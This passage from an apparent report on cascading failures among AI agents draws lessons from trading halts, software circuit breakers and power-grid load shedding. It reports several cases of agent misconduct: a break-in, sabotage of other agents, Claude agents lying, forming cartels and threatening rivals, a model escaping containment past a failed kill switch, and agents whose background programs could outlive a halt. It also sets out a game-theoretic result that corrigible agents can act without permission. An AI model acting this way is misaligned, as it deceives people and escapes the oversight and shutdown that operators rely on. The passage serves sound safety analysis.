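Language-model agents are much slower than trading programs, so people have more time to step in. That extra time helps only if someone is monitoring the agents, and OpenAI took about a week to notice what its agents were doing.

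Unlike relays, the agents can also explain themselves. Investigators learned far more from the OpenAI agents' written reasoning than they could have from a record of actions alone. But each agent can explain only what it knows. In the valve example, every agent could give an honest and sensible reason for its order without mentioning that 150 others were giving the same reason.

Language-model agents can negotiate too. Some Claude agents agreed to truces, whereas the Iberian relays had no way to agree on which plants should stay connected. Negotiation also lets sellers agree on a minimum price, as other Claude agents did. It is safest when the agents can consult the people their agreement would harm.

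A trading program with fixed rules stops when an exchange pauses the market because it cannot look for a way around the pause. A language-model agent might find another market or use another agent's account. Older automation may therefore be a better guide to how a cascade starts than to how easily people can stop it.

### Would aligning each agent be enough?

The worst behaviour in the 2026 cases was also bad behaviour by individual agents. An agent that reliably refused to attack other companies would not have joined the break-in, however many others had. One that asked a human about contradictory orders would not have sabotaged its colleagues. This partly supports the objection that AI developers should concentrate on aligning each agent.

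Better alignment would probably reduce copied misbehaviour and conflict a great deal. It would help less with the other four threats, because the agents in those cases may already be doing what their owners want. A purchasing agent that orders extra valves is serving its factory, and a pricing agent that avoids a price war is earning its owner more money. An agent could instead weigh everyone's interests, but it would still need to know what the other agents will do.

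Checking each agent separately can also miss the harm. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had divided a spying campaign into innocent-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. The hackers were clearly to blame, but the case shows that individually acceptable tasks can be harmful in combination.

Training that protects one agent can make a group of agents behave worse. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation of competing vending machines, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened its rivals. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anthropic attributed this to training in business and in resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

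#### Two agents that will not wait for permission

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives a more formal reply. It studies corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, and shows that two agents that are each corrigible alone can fail to be corrigible together.

Their starting point is a game with one agent, which can act at once, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. The human knows the action's true value but sometimes chooses badly. The agent has only an estimate, a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. If β measures how error-prone the human is, the agent waits when

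|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β

An agent gains more from asking when it is uncertain and less when the human is error-prone. When σ and β are both 1, the agent waits if its estimate is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The table shows each agent's expected value for each combination of choices, with agent 1's figure first. It leaves out agent 1's option of switching itself off, which is never its best choice.

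| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |

When agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers to wait, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting. But if agent 2 might run its campaign, waiting becomes risky, because the manager could choose to run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 1 therefore does better by acting, whether agent 2 acts or waits. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 does better by acting too, because it expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting. Both launch their campaigns without permission, although each expected a better result if both had waited.

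Agrawal and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. In that case, each agent's choice does not depend on the other's. But even a small departure from that sum can be enough to cause it. If running both campaigns added a bonus of 0.15, an agent with an estimate of 0.4 would treat its campaign as worth 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5, so it would stop waiting.

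The advertising example is fragile, since each agent initially preferred waiting by only 0.01. The agents also choose at the same moment, cannot talk to each other, and disagree sharply about which campaign is good. More importantly, they wait only when they calculate that waiting is better. An agent with a firm rule to ask first would still ask, whatever the other did. The result is therefore a good argument against relying on uncertainty to keep agents obedient, but a weaker one against alignment in general.

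An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has an example in which communication might help. Two countries have AI systems that respond to cyberattacks. Each system scores 6 if both wait for their governments and 3 if both act without waiting. If only one acts, it scores 4 and the other 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes, because each system does best by matching what it expects the other to do. Each system may be willing to wait, but it also needs a reason to believe that the other will.

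### The slow, economy-wide version

Some researchers expect a similar failure to spread through the whole economy over many years. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a "production web" in which companies hand their management to AI because those that do outcompete the rest. The automated companies trade more and more with one another and eventually use up resources that people need to live, although nobody chose this. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation, and that this dependence would weaken as AI replaced both. They expect economic power to erode political power as well, so people could not count on votes, laws and property to protect them. The competitive pressure is real, and each step could look like an improvement,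 just as calm prices do. But the rest of the argument is a forecast, and the six cases offer little help in judging it because none of them involved people permanently losing control.

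## Trading halts: when they worked and when they made things worse

For more than 30 years, stock exchanges have used circuit breakers, rules that automatically stop activity once it crosses a limit. The simplest kind is a trading halt. Halts seem to have ended one crash within seconds but sped up another.

### How a halt breaks the loop

During a halt there are no trades, so programs that sell when the price falls have no new price to react to. *Critical Market Crashes* explains that a halt also gives brokers time to ask clients for instructions or for more margin (money that traders deposit to cover possible losses), and to check that everyone can still pay.

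A halt can also give more buyers time to bid. Exchanges often end a halt with an auction, which fills many orders at a single price. For example, a fund might want to sell 500 contracts at any price when there are bids for 100 each at $100, $99, $98, $97 and $96. In ordinary trading, the sale would use up all five bids and push the price down to $96. If a halt gives other buyers time to bid for 400 more at $99, the auction can sell all 500 at $99.

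The Chicago exchange's pause on 6 May 2010 came from a safeguard called Stop Logic. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, it acts when a chain of stop-loss orders would otherwise move the price beyond a set limit, which for the E-mini was six index points, or roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders can still place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carries out no trades. After 5 to 20 seconds, depending on the contract, an auction like the one that opens each trading day sets a new price.

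The E-mini's five-second pause was too short for most people to act, but long enough for some 600 of the eight-millisecond reactions with which orders in New Jersey followed prices in Chicago. The market was short of buyers that afternoon rather than news, and the pause let buyers' programs add bids without the price dropping further. It probably did little to slow the fund's selling program, since five seconds without trades removes only about 8% of a minute's volume.

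Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, found a similar pattern in later five-minute pauses on the Nasdaq exchange. Traders moved their offers to a new price level soon after a pause began, so having a pause seemed to matter more than how long it lasted. Still, the E-mini's recovery is a single case, and the price might have recovered without a pause.

### From the 1987 crash to price bands

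The Dow fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady concluded that the disorder itself had interrupted trading, and it preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the US exchanges wrote with advisers from trading firms, describes the rules that followed. From 1988, a fall of 250 points in the Dow stopped trading for an hour, and one of 400 points stopped it for two. Those were declines of 12% and 19% at the time, but the percentages shrank as share prices rose. The exchanges later shortened the halts and raised the limits to 350 and 550 points, but the new limits were still too low to keep up with share prices.

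The first halt came at 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997, when the Dow was down only 4.54%. Trading resumed at 3:06, and within 24 minutes prices had reached the second limit, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff noted that the Dow had fallen by as large a percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945, and found little evidence that the market had been running out of buyers. The two limits were close together, and the threat of closure may have added to the selling.

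In 1998 the exchanges switched to halting trading when the Dow fell by 10%, 20% or 30%. The Flash Crash did not trigger a halt because the Dow fell only about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the first limit did not apply after 2:30 p.m. and the crash began at 2:32.

Regulators then added protection for individual shares. From June 2010, a share stopped trading for five minutes if its price moved more than 10% within five minutes. From April 2013, price bands gradually replaced this rule. The bands typically lie 5% above and below a share's average price over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses if the price moves outside them. Exchanges also lowered the market-wide limits. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%.

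### A thousand halts in one morning

The price bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower. The bands triggered 1,278 halts, according to an SEC research note described in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds like SPY. These products averaged more than three halts each, so one pause often failed to settle the price.

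Arbitrageurs can keep such a fund's price close to the value of its holdings only if the underlying shares are trading. That morning, safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange delayed the opening of nearly half of them. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said that some funds appeared to have traded well below the value of their holdings, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. The safeguards, each meant to protect a single security, together cut the funds off from many of the prices they were supposed to track.

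Missing prices do not fully explain the swings, because a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly although every Nasdaq share opened on time. 80% of exchange-traded products had no halt. The law firm Katten notes that the SEC staff also examined the exchanges' lack of a uniform approach.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after violent price swings the year before. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that the index reached both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January. On 4 January, it reached the second limit only seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, the whole session lasted 30 minutes, and regulators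 suspended the rule the same day.

China had chosen nearly the same limits that failed in the United States in 1997, when trading halted after falls of about 4.5% and 7%. In both countries, anyone still holding shares when trading resumed after the first halt knew that a further fall of 2 or 3 percentage points would close the market and prevent them from selling until the next day. It made sense for each of them to sell at once, but their combined selling caused the market to close.

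*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the halts did not stabilise the market and delayed its adjustment to a new price. That is probably right, although we cannot tell from two days of trading how far prices would have fallen without the rule.

### March 2020

The first and second American limits were six percentage points apart. In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 reached the first limit on four days.

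| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The S&P 500 fell further after every halt but never reached the second limit. All shares in the index were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and quoted prices soon became less volatile. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had apparently calmed the market without doing harm.

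The evidence that the halts calmed the market is weaker than the evidence that trading reopened in an orderly way. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, and share prices are usually most volatile in the morning, so prices might have settled down without a halt. The exchanges were also evaluating their own rule. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results. Volatility rose right after trading resumed, as did the spread, the gap between the best prices to buy and to sell. But the halts also increased buying of the shares that had fallen most.

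The halts don't deserve blame for failing to reverse the falls. Hautsch and Horvath cite research on the New York Stock Exchange from 1974 to 1988 showing that prices tended to keep moving in the same direction after a halt caused by news, but to reverse after one caused by a shortage of buyers or sellers. The Flash Crash was mostly a shortage of buyers. In March 2020 investors had good reason to think companies were worth less, so a halt could only make the fall more orderly.

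### The magnet effect

Critics say a fixed limit encourages nervous investors to sell before trading stops, as Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) reported. Economists call this the magnet effect because the limit seems to pull the price towards it.

Chen and colleagues showed how the effect could arise even among well-informed investors in a smoothly working market. Their model has an optimist, who may borrow to buy shares, and a pessimist. Without a breaker, the share price is an average of their valuations, weighted by their wealth. If a breaker closes the market, the optimist can't sell to repay the loan, so borrowing becomes too dangerous. The optimist therefore sells as the limit approaches, and at the limit the price reflects only the pessimist's view.

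Suppose the optimist values a share at $100 and the pessimist at $80. If the optimist has 90% of the wealth, the price without a breaker is about $98, and the threat of closure can pull it down by $18, to the pessimist's $80. If they are equally rich, the price starts at $90 and can fall by only $10. This explains the model's surprising result that a breaker amplifies volatility more when pessimists own less of the market.

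In the model, the market stays closed until the end of the day, which resembles China's second limit more than a 15-minute pause. The model also leaves out most of the problems that a halt could fix. In the published version, under the same title, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found that a breaker could make investors better or worse off overall. They also report market data that support the magnet effect. According to MIT Sloan, where several of the researchers work, their test used E-mini data from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the price was from the next halt.

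A magnet effect occurs when traders rush to sell before an expected halt and so help trigger it. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group found no such effect at the 7% and 13% limits. The S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, also found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March halts.

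These observations rule out an irresistible pull but not a moderate one. Three of the halts came so soon after the opening that traders had little time to rush. More importantly, the MWCB Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20% limit, which closes the market for the day, because the index has never come near it under the current rules. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because the clearest examples of a rush, in 1997 and 2016, both came before a closure for the day, while the evidence against a magnet effect comes from limits that stop trading for 15 minutes.

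### No twin without a halt

No one can observe how a halted crash would have gone if trading had continued. Comparing shares whose trading paused with shares whose trading did not is misleading, because pauses happen when prices are already moving violently.

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found that a pause reduced a share's volatility over the next half hour by about 31%. They studied the 500 most valuable companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2014 to 2021. Tokyo sets its price limits in yen, so the percentage move that triggers a pause depends on the share price. A limit of 30 yen is 3% of a 1,000-yen share but only 2% of a 1,500-yen share, so the second is more likely to pause after the same percentage move. The researchers used these differences, which have little to do with a company's news, as a natural experiment. A simple comparison would have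 been badly misleading, because in it pauses seemed to make shares more volatile afterwards.

This seems to be because traders placed new orders against the direction of the price move during the pauses. By the time trading resumed, prices had reversed about 14% of the move. On 13 March 2020, for example, orders for Toyota shares at 9:00 a.m. implied a price 7.3% below the previous close. The exchange widened the permitted price range every three minutes while buyers came in, and the shares opened at 9:09 down 6.1%.

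Trading pauses helped less when the whole market was moving sharply, and less for shares that had recently fallen or been very volatile, so they were least effective in crash-like conditions.

Hautsch and Horvath reached a less favourable conclusion about Nasdaq. They compared 1,513 pauses between 2010 and 2014 with similar price moves before the pause rules existed. Pauses helped traders find a new price, and some traders were more willing to trade against the trend when they knew a pause was available. But volatility was higher before a pause and for up to 30 minutes afterwards, and spreads were wider. In the published version (2019), they conclude that pauses do not cool markets off.

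The markets differed in ways that could explain this. Tokyo's pauses usually followed price moves of 1.5 to 3% in large companies' shares at the opening, and could end as soon as enough buyers or sellers arrived. Nasdaq's followed larger moves, mostly in small companies' shares, and lasted a fixed five minutes.

The two studies also measure different things. Kasahara and Yamada measure what a pause does in a market where everyone already expects pauses. If the rule itself makes traders nervous, it affects both the shares that pause and those that do not, so their comparison largely misses that effect. Hautsch and Horvath can detect it, but only by comparing different years, between which the market may have changed in other ways. The Tokyo result is the more convincing evidence that a pause can help once prices have moved, but it is much weaker evidence on whether having the rule makes such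 moves more common.

Evidence on market-wide halts is scarcer still. The American breakers stopped trading on only five days between 1988 and March 2020.

### Crypto-currencies without a common halt

Cryptocurrency exchanges operate around the clock, and no common halt covers them. Many of their customers trade perpetual futures, contracts that never expire and let people bet far more than they deposit. A trader who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole deposit if the price falls 10%. To protect itself, the exchange automatically sells the position when the deposit runs low. That sale lowers the price and puts the next trader's deposit at risk.

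On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports, and bitcoin fell more than 14% from its high that day, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. Amberdata's *How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* counts $9.89 billion of trading positions forcibly closed in 14 hours, 70% of them within 40 minutes. Other estimates are about twice as high, including the $19 billion to $20 billion in CryptoSlate's *Weekend ‘Crypto Black Friday’ liquidation cascade*. CryptoSlate's total includes over $10 billion on one exchange, Hyperliquid, so Amberdata's count probably leaves out some exchanges. On Binance, another exchange, one token briefly fell from $4 to a tenth of a cent, much as Accenture's shares had fallen to one cent in 2010.

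When the price falls too fast for a forced sale to cover the loss, the exchange's insurance fund pays the difference. Binance used about $188 million of its fund, according to insights4vc's *Inside the $19B Flash Crash*. If the fund is not enough, the exchange turns to auto-deleveraging, which *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) defines as a fixed rule for taking profits from winning positions to fill the gap. Several large exchanges used auto-deleveraging on 10 and 11 October. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) cites an estimate that 95% of trading in perpetual futures is on exchanges that use a queue to decide whose positions to cut.

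Auto-deleveraging keeps the exchange solvent by passing losses to customers who could pay their debts, and some of those customers were hedging rather than betting on a fall. Suppose a trader owns $10,000 of a token and has an equal bet against it as insurance. After a 30% fall, the loss on the token and the gain on the bet cancel out. If the exchange then closes the bet, the trader has $7,000 of a falling token and no protection, and may well sell it. The exchange protects itself by pushing the danger onto others, as the relays did in the Iberian blackout. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* says the combination of heavy borrowing and auto-deleveraging turned the sell-off into a spiral. It adds that frozen exchange websites and apps stopped some traders from managing their risk.

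At least 1.6 million accounts suffered forced closures in the October crypto crash, according to SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*. Jenna Wright of LMAX Group, which runs trading venues, argues in *October's crash shows crypto has come of age* that the market broadly passed the test, but that describes the exchanges better than their customers. A halt across exchanges might have given those customers time to add money and buyers time to return. But part of the fall would probably have happened anyway because the tariff news was real, and the main cause of the crash is still in dispute.

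### Designing a halt

A halt should cover every market the cascade can spread through. In March 2020 the American stock exchanges stopped automatically, but the Chicago exchange stopped futures by hand about a minute later, after hearing the news on a conference call. Roughly 4,400 contracts traded during these delays over the four halts. The delays did no obvious damage, but the steepest fall in 2010 lasted less than four minutes. The coordinated rules also do not apply outside regular trading hours, as the trading firm Optiver points out in *Market-wide circuit breakers*. By analogy, a halt on AI purchasing agents would have to cover every supplier they could turn to.

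Limits need to be wide enough that ordinary bad days do not reach them, and far enough apart that the first halt does not start a rush towards the second. Chen and colleagues warn that prices from before a breaker existed are a poor guide to setting its limits, because the breaker changes how people trade and will go off more often than those prices suggest. After China's circuit breaker failed, an American advisory subcommittee wanted to raise the first limit from 7% back to 10%. The MWCB Working Group kept it at 7%, noting that the S&P 500 had fallen that far during the day only 16 times since 1962.

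The restart needs as much planning as the halt. In *Nasdaq Trading Halts* (2002), Christie, Corwin and Harris studied halts that Nasdaq called because of company news. When trading resumed after only five minutes of posting prices, spreads more than doubled and volatility rose to over nine times its normal level. When it resumed the next day, after 90 minutes of posting prices, spreads barely changed and volatility rose much less. Traders also had a night to digest the news, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a five-second halt can be enough when a market lacks only buyers, but people need longer to work out what news means.

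When every market is closed, traders cannot see what price buyers would accept. Since October 2020 the Chicago exchange has therefore reopened its share-index futures five minutes before the shares. Nasdaq has also changed its reopening auctions, which in March 2020 had no rule for extending an auction when the price moved too far. Exchange-traded products that reopened without such a rule were more likely to need another pause within half an hour.

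## Throttling, load shedding and isolation in computing and power

A trading halt stops everyone at once. Cloud services and power grids have to keep running, so their engineers slow some activity down, drop some of the load, or cut off one section to protect the rest.

### Retries

When a call from one program to another fails, the first program usually tries again. If the second program is already overloaded, the retry adds to its load. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" because a program that retries takes more of the second program's time to improve its own chance of success.

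The extra load multiplies when programs call one another in layers. Suppose a customer's click passes through four layers of programs on its way to an overloaded database, and each layer retries a failed call up to three times. Each call that reaches a layer can become four calls to the next, so the database may receive 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 calls for one click.

Google's *Handling Overload* describes a better limit, called a retry budget. A program may retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. Even if every call fails, each layer multiplies the load by only about 1.1, and four layers multiply it by 1.1⁴, or about 1.5. The budget has very little effect in normal conditions. If 2% of calls fail, the program can still retry all of them.

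Many programs wait longer before retrying after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four (exponential backoff). But if 1,000 programs fail together and all wait exactly one second, the server gets 1,000 calls at once again. A random delay (jitter) of up to ten seconds would spread them out to about 100 a second. Brooker (2015), in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, simulated 100 programs competing to update the same record, and random delays cut the number of calls by more than half. Most of Amazon's toolkits for programmers now include the method.

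A velocity limit caps how quickly an automatic system can make changes. Suppose a testing program wrongly concludes that 80 of 100 servers are broken. With a limit of ten removals an hour, 90 servers are still in service an hour later, and staff have had time to notice the mistake. If the 80 servers really are broken, however, the limit delays their removal. Amazon planned such a limit after its October 2025 outage.

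### Software circuit breakers

The software engineer Michael Nygard popularised a stronger measure, the software circuit breaker, in his 2007 book *Release It!*. It sits between a program and a service it calls. Its states are named after those of an electrical switch, so calls go through while it is closed, and the breaker counts failures. Once failures pass a set limit, it opens and rejects every call immediately, which gives the service time to recover. After a while it becomes half-open and lets a few test calls through. It closes again if they succeed and reopens if they fail.

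A breaker has only two settings, which is a weakness when a service is partly broken. For example, if a shop stores its customers' records across ten machines and one machine fails, about 10% of calls will fail. A breaker with a failure limit of 5% will then open and cut off the other nine machines too, so the fault will affect all of the customers instead of a tenth of them.

Engineers at Amazon are wary of breakers for related reasons. They find the sudden switch between states hard to test and say it can make recovery much slower. They prefer to limit retries with a token bucket, in which each retry uses a token and new tokens arrive at a fixed rate. When the tokens run out, retries slow to that rate, but first attempts still go through.

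Google's alternative is a breaker that opens gradually. Each program keeps track of how many requests it has attempted in the last two minutes and how many the service has accepted. It then drops new requests at random, before sending them, with probability

(attempted − 2 × accepted) ÷ (attempted + 1)

or zero if that is negative. A program that attempted 1,000 requests and had 300 accepted would drop about 40% of new ones. As the service recovers and accepts more, the share falls smoothly to zero. Google reports that request rates stay stable with this method, and that even a badly overloaded server rejects only about one request for each one it processes.

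Safeguards that remove servers can also spread a failure. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* warns about load balancers that avoid any server that has returned errors. The remaining servers have to do that server's work, so they start to return errors too. During the Amazon outage, faulty health tests removed healthy load-balancing machines and also led to the shutdown of servers needed by Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs.

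Another safeguard failed that night. According to AWS, Amazon's customer support site was designed to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. The system kept responding but gave invalid responses, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate customers.

Load shedding was more successful. Engineers held back Lambda's background jobs so that it could serve requests customers were waiting for. Google routinely sheds load by labelling every request with one of four levels of importance and dropping the least important first.

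Load shedding has to start early, because once a service begins to collapse, it can recover only if traffic falls far below the level it normally handles. In Google's example, a service runs well at 10,000 requests a second, but its servers start to crash at 11,000. Cutting traffic to 9,000 doesn't help, because most of the servers are already down. If only 10% of them are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the rest can restart and stay up.

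Most of this evidence comes from engineers describing their own companies' systems, without a comparison group. Google and Amazon have used these methods for years, which is a good sign that they help, but neither company says how often its safeguards misfire. The case for retry budgets is stronger than the case for breakers, because a budget's benefit follows from simple multiplication and it never blocks a first attempt.

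### Load shedding and islands on the grid

A power grid has to match supply and demand from second to second, so load shedding there is a race. If generation suddenly falls short, the frequency of a European grid drops from 50 hertz (cycles a second) at a rate of roughly

50 × shortage ÷ (2 × H) hertz per second

The shortage is a fraction of the generators' capacity, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their spinning parts could supply full output. With an H of 4 seconds, a 10% shortage lowers the frequency by about 0.6 hertz every second, and a 50% shortage by about 3.1. If relays start disconnecting customers at 49 hertz and power plants disconnect to protect themselves at 47.5, the relays have 2.4 seconds to restore the balance with a 10% shortage, but less than half a second with a 50% shortage.

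Grids can also split into islands, separate areas that each run on their own generators. This can stop a failure from spreading, but an island keeps running only if its supply roughly matches its demand. In the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025, a broken wire disconnected a major line, and generation in one part of the grid then fell unexpectedly. Other lines became overloaded, and one disconnected. The last two connections to the affected area then disconnected too, leaving an island with far too little generation. ENTSO-E found that automatic load shedding could not stop the frequency from dropping, and the island collapsed immediately.

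Load shedding had failed in Spain that April for a different reason. The underlying problem was high voltage, and load shedding was designed for a moderate shortage of power, where it works best.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and the Canadian province of Ontario lost power. A joint US–Canadian task force traced the start of the blackout to Ohio, where three high-voltage lines had sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had not trimmed. Its alarm software had also failed, so its operators did not realise how serious the problem was.

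At 4:05 p.m. another major Ohio line, between the Sammis and Star substations, disconnected, although it had touched nothing and had no fault. Its relay checked for short circuits by dividing voltage by current, because a short circuit sharply raises the current and lowers the voltage. A heavy overload also lowers this ratio.

For example, a line at 200,000 volts and 1,000 amps has a voltage-to-current ratio of 200 ohms. If the current doubles and the voltage drops by 10%, the ratio falls to 90 ohms. A relay that protects only its own line might trip at 40 ohms, so it would leave the line connected. But a backup relay, which must also detect faults on lines farther away, might trip at 100 ohms and disconnect a working line when the grid most needed it. The power would then shift to neighbouring lines and lower their ratios too.

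The task force found that backup relays of this kind disconnected line after line and helped the blackout spread. The cascade was essentially over within about eight minutes. By then, more than 500 generating units had shut down, many through their own protection. Large hydroelectric plants kept part of western New York running as an electrical island, which operators later used to restore power elsewhere.

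The task force estimated that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped might have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy therefore deserves much of the blame for the start, since it had not trimmed its trees and its control room operators could not see the state of the grid. The relays better explain how the problem spread from Ohio to New York.

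The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, later changed the rules for relays. A line's relays must now generally tolerate 150% of its highest seasonal rating, even when the voltage is 15% below normal. This leaves overloads to operators, who usually have minutes to respond before a line overheats. It's a sensible trade-off, but it depends on operators being able to see what is happening, and FirstEnergy's operators couldn't.

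A separate standard covers ride-through, a generator's ability to stay connected during a disturbance. It sets a range of voltages and frequencies within which the generator's protection must not disconnect it. Such a rule only helps if owners follow it. Spain had a similar rule, but the plants near Granada disconnected well inside the permitted range.

### Data centres in Virginia

The American ride-through standard applied to generators but not to their customers, who had always seemed too small to matter. On 10 July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia disconnected about 1,500 MW of demand almost at once.

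NERC's review of the incident found that a lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from voltage surges, had failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic controls disconnected the line, then reconnected it in case the fault had cleared. The fault remained, and the controls repeated the cycle, resulting in six short circuits in 82 seconds, each with a brief dip in voltage. The repeated reconnections were much like the retries of an overloaded computer service.

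Each dip was too short to do much harm. But many data centres had backup power systems that counted the dips and switched the site to its own batteries and generators after three within a minute. The sites all had the same dips and used similar rules, so they left the grid together. Staff then had to reconnect many of them by hand.

The sudden surplus of power raised the grid's frequency slightly and its voltage more, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. Nobody lost power. Grid operators had long planned for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but had planned much less for the sudden loss of that much demand. A larger group of data centres following the same rule could do more damage.

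It is prudent for one data centre to disconnect from an unreliable grid, but dangerous if its neighbours all follow the same rule. The Ohio relays and programs that retry failed calls have the same problem. A local protective device helps only if its settings allow for what the other devices will do. Designers can check this by estimating how much the system would lose if every device with the same setting acted at once. If the loss would be too great, they can vary the settings or cap the total loss. On a power grid, NERC can require owners to do so, but no equivalent body exists for AI agents.

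### Limits and halt orders for AI agents

Companies that sell access to AI models limit how many requests a customer can send each minute, and many let customers cap their spending. These limits can stop a single runaway agent, but they may not prevent an overload caused by many agents that each stay within their limits. In an example from Google, four products share a pool of 10,000 processors but have quotas that add up to 13,000. This is usually safe because the products are unlikely to all need their full quotas at the same time. It is much less safe for agents that run on the same model, because they may all react to the same event.

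An owner that runs every agent has the most control. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an agent also shut down any helper agents it started, since these could otherwise keep running unsupervised. They also suggest giving agents a fixed lifespan and capping the number of helpers and how often they can call other services.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system that tracks the jobs its models run in research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a model stops producing output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop its job. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how the system works. Each time a job requests more output from a model, the software checks whether the job still has permission. The delay arises because the software briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software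 refuses all requests.

That last choice suits research, where an unnecessary pause does little harm. It would be riskier for agents running a hospital or a power plant, because a fault in the central system would stop them all at once. For now, Control Room covers OpenAI's frontier research, and the company handles its public services separately. OpenAI had reason to be cautious. In September a research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering, and a kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

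The 35 seconds start only once a person or a monitoring system has decided to act. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that, under a rule from August, OpenAI halts a flagged process unless staff show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. If that many agents each acted once every ten seconds, they would take about 2,450 actions in 35 seconds and 126,000 in half an hour.

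Cutting off a model's output also may not stop ordinary programs that its agents have already started elsewhere. The Claude agents that flooded a job queue used background programs that could have kept submitting jobs after the agents had stopped.

#### Agents with different owners

When several organisations share a marketplace or platform, no single owner can halt all the agents. Reid and colleagues doubt that voluntary restraint would work, because an organisation that holds its agents back loses out to those that don't. They propose that the platform set quotas or charge for shared resources, and respond to heavy use in steps, first slowing requests and eventually pausing the whole system. They would keep the exact limits secret so that agents cannot exploit them. Secrecy might also reduce the rush to act before a halt, which stock exchanges may encourage by publishing their limits. However,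 it would make it harder for honest users to plan around the rules.

They also propose a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. Suppose 100,000 shopping agents all decide to switch to the same energy supplier after a small price cut. A uniform one-day delay would give the supplier time to prepare, but all 100,000 customers would still arrive together. Random delays spread over a week would reduce the peak to about 14,000 a day, for the same reason that jitter helps an overloaded server.

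Nobody can enforce even that much on the open internet. Reid and colleagues advise organisations either to restrict their agents to narrow tasks or to rely on voluntary standards for checking who an unknown agent works for, though much of the infrastructure for these checks is immature. Payment networks may offer one point of control. Mastercard's system for agent purchases lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made the purchase, so they could in principle slow or block such purchases. This would not affect agents that never pay for anything.

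Amazon could stop all of its own updaters at once, but nobody can do that with all the world's AI agents. A developer can cut off agents that use its own servers, but not agents that run on a downloaded model on someone else's computer or on a competitor's service. It also can't take back goods that a supplier has already shipped on an agent's order.

#### Separate markets for agents

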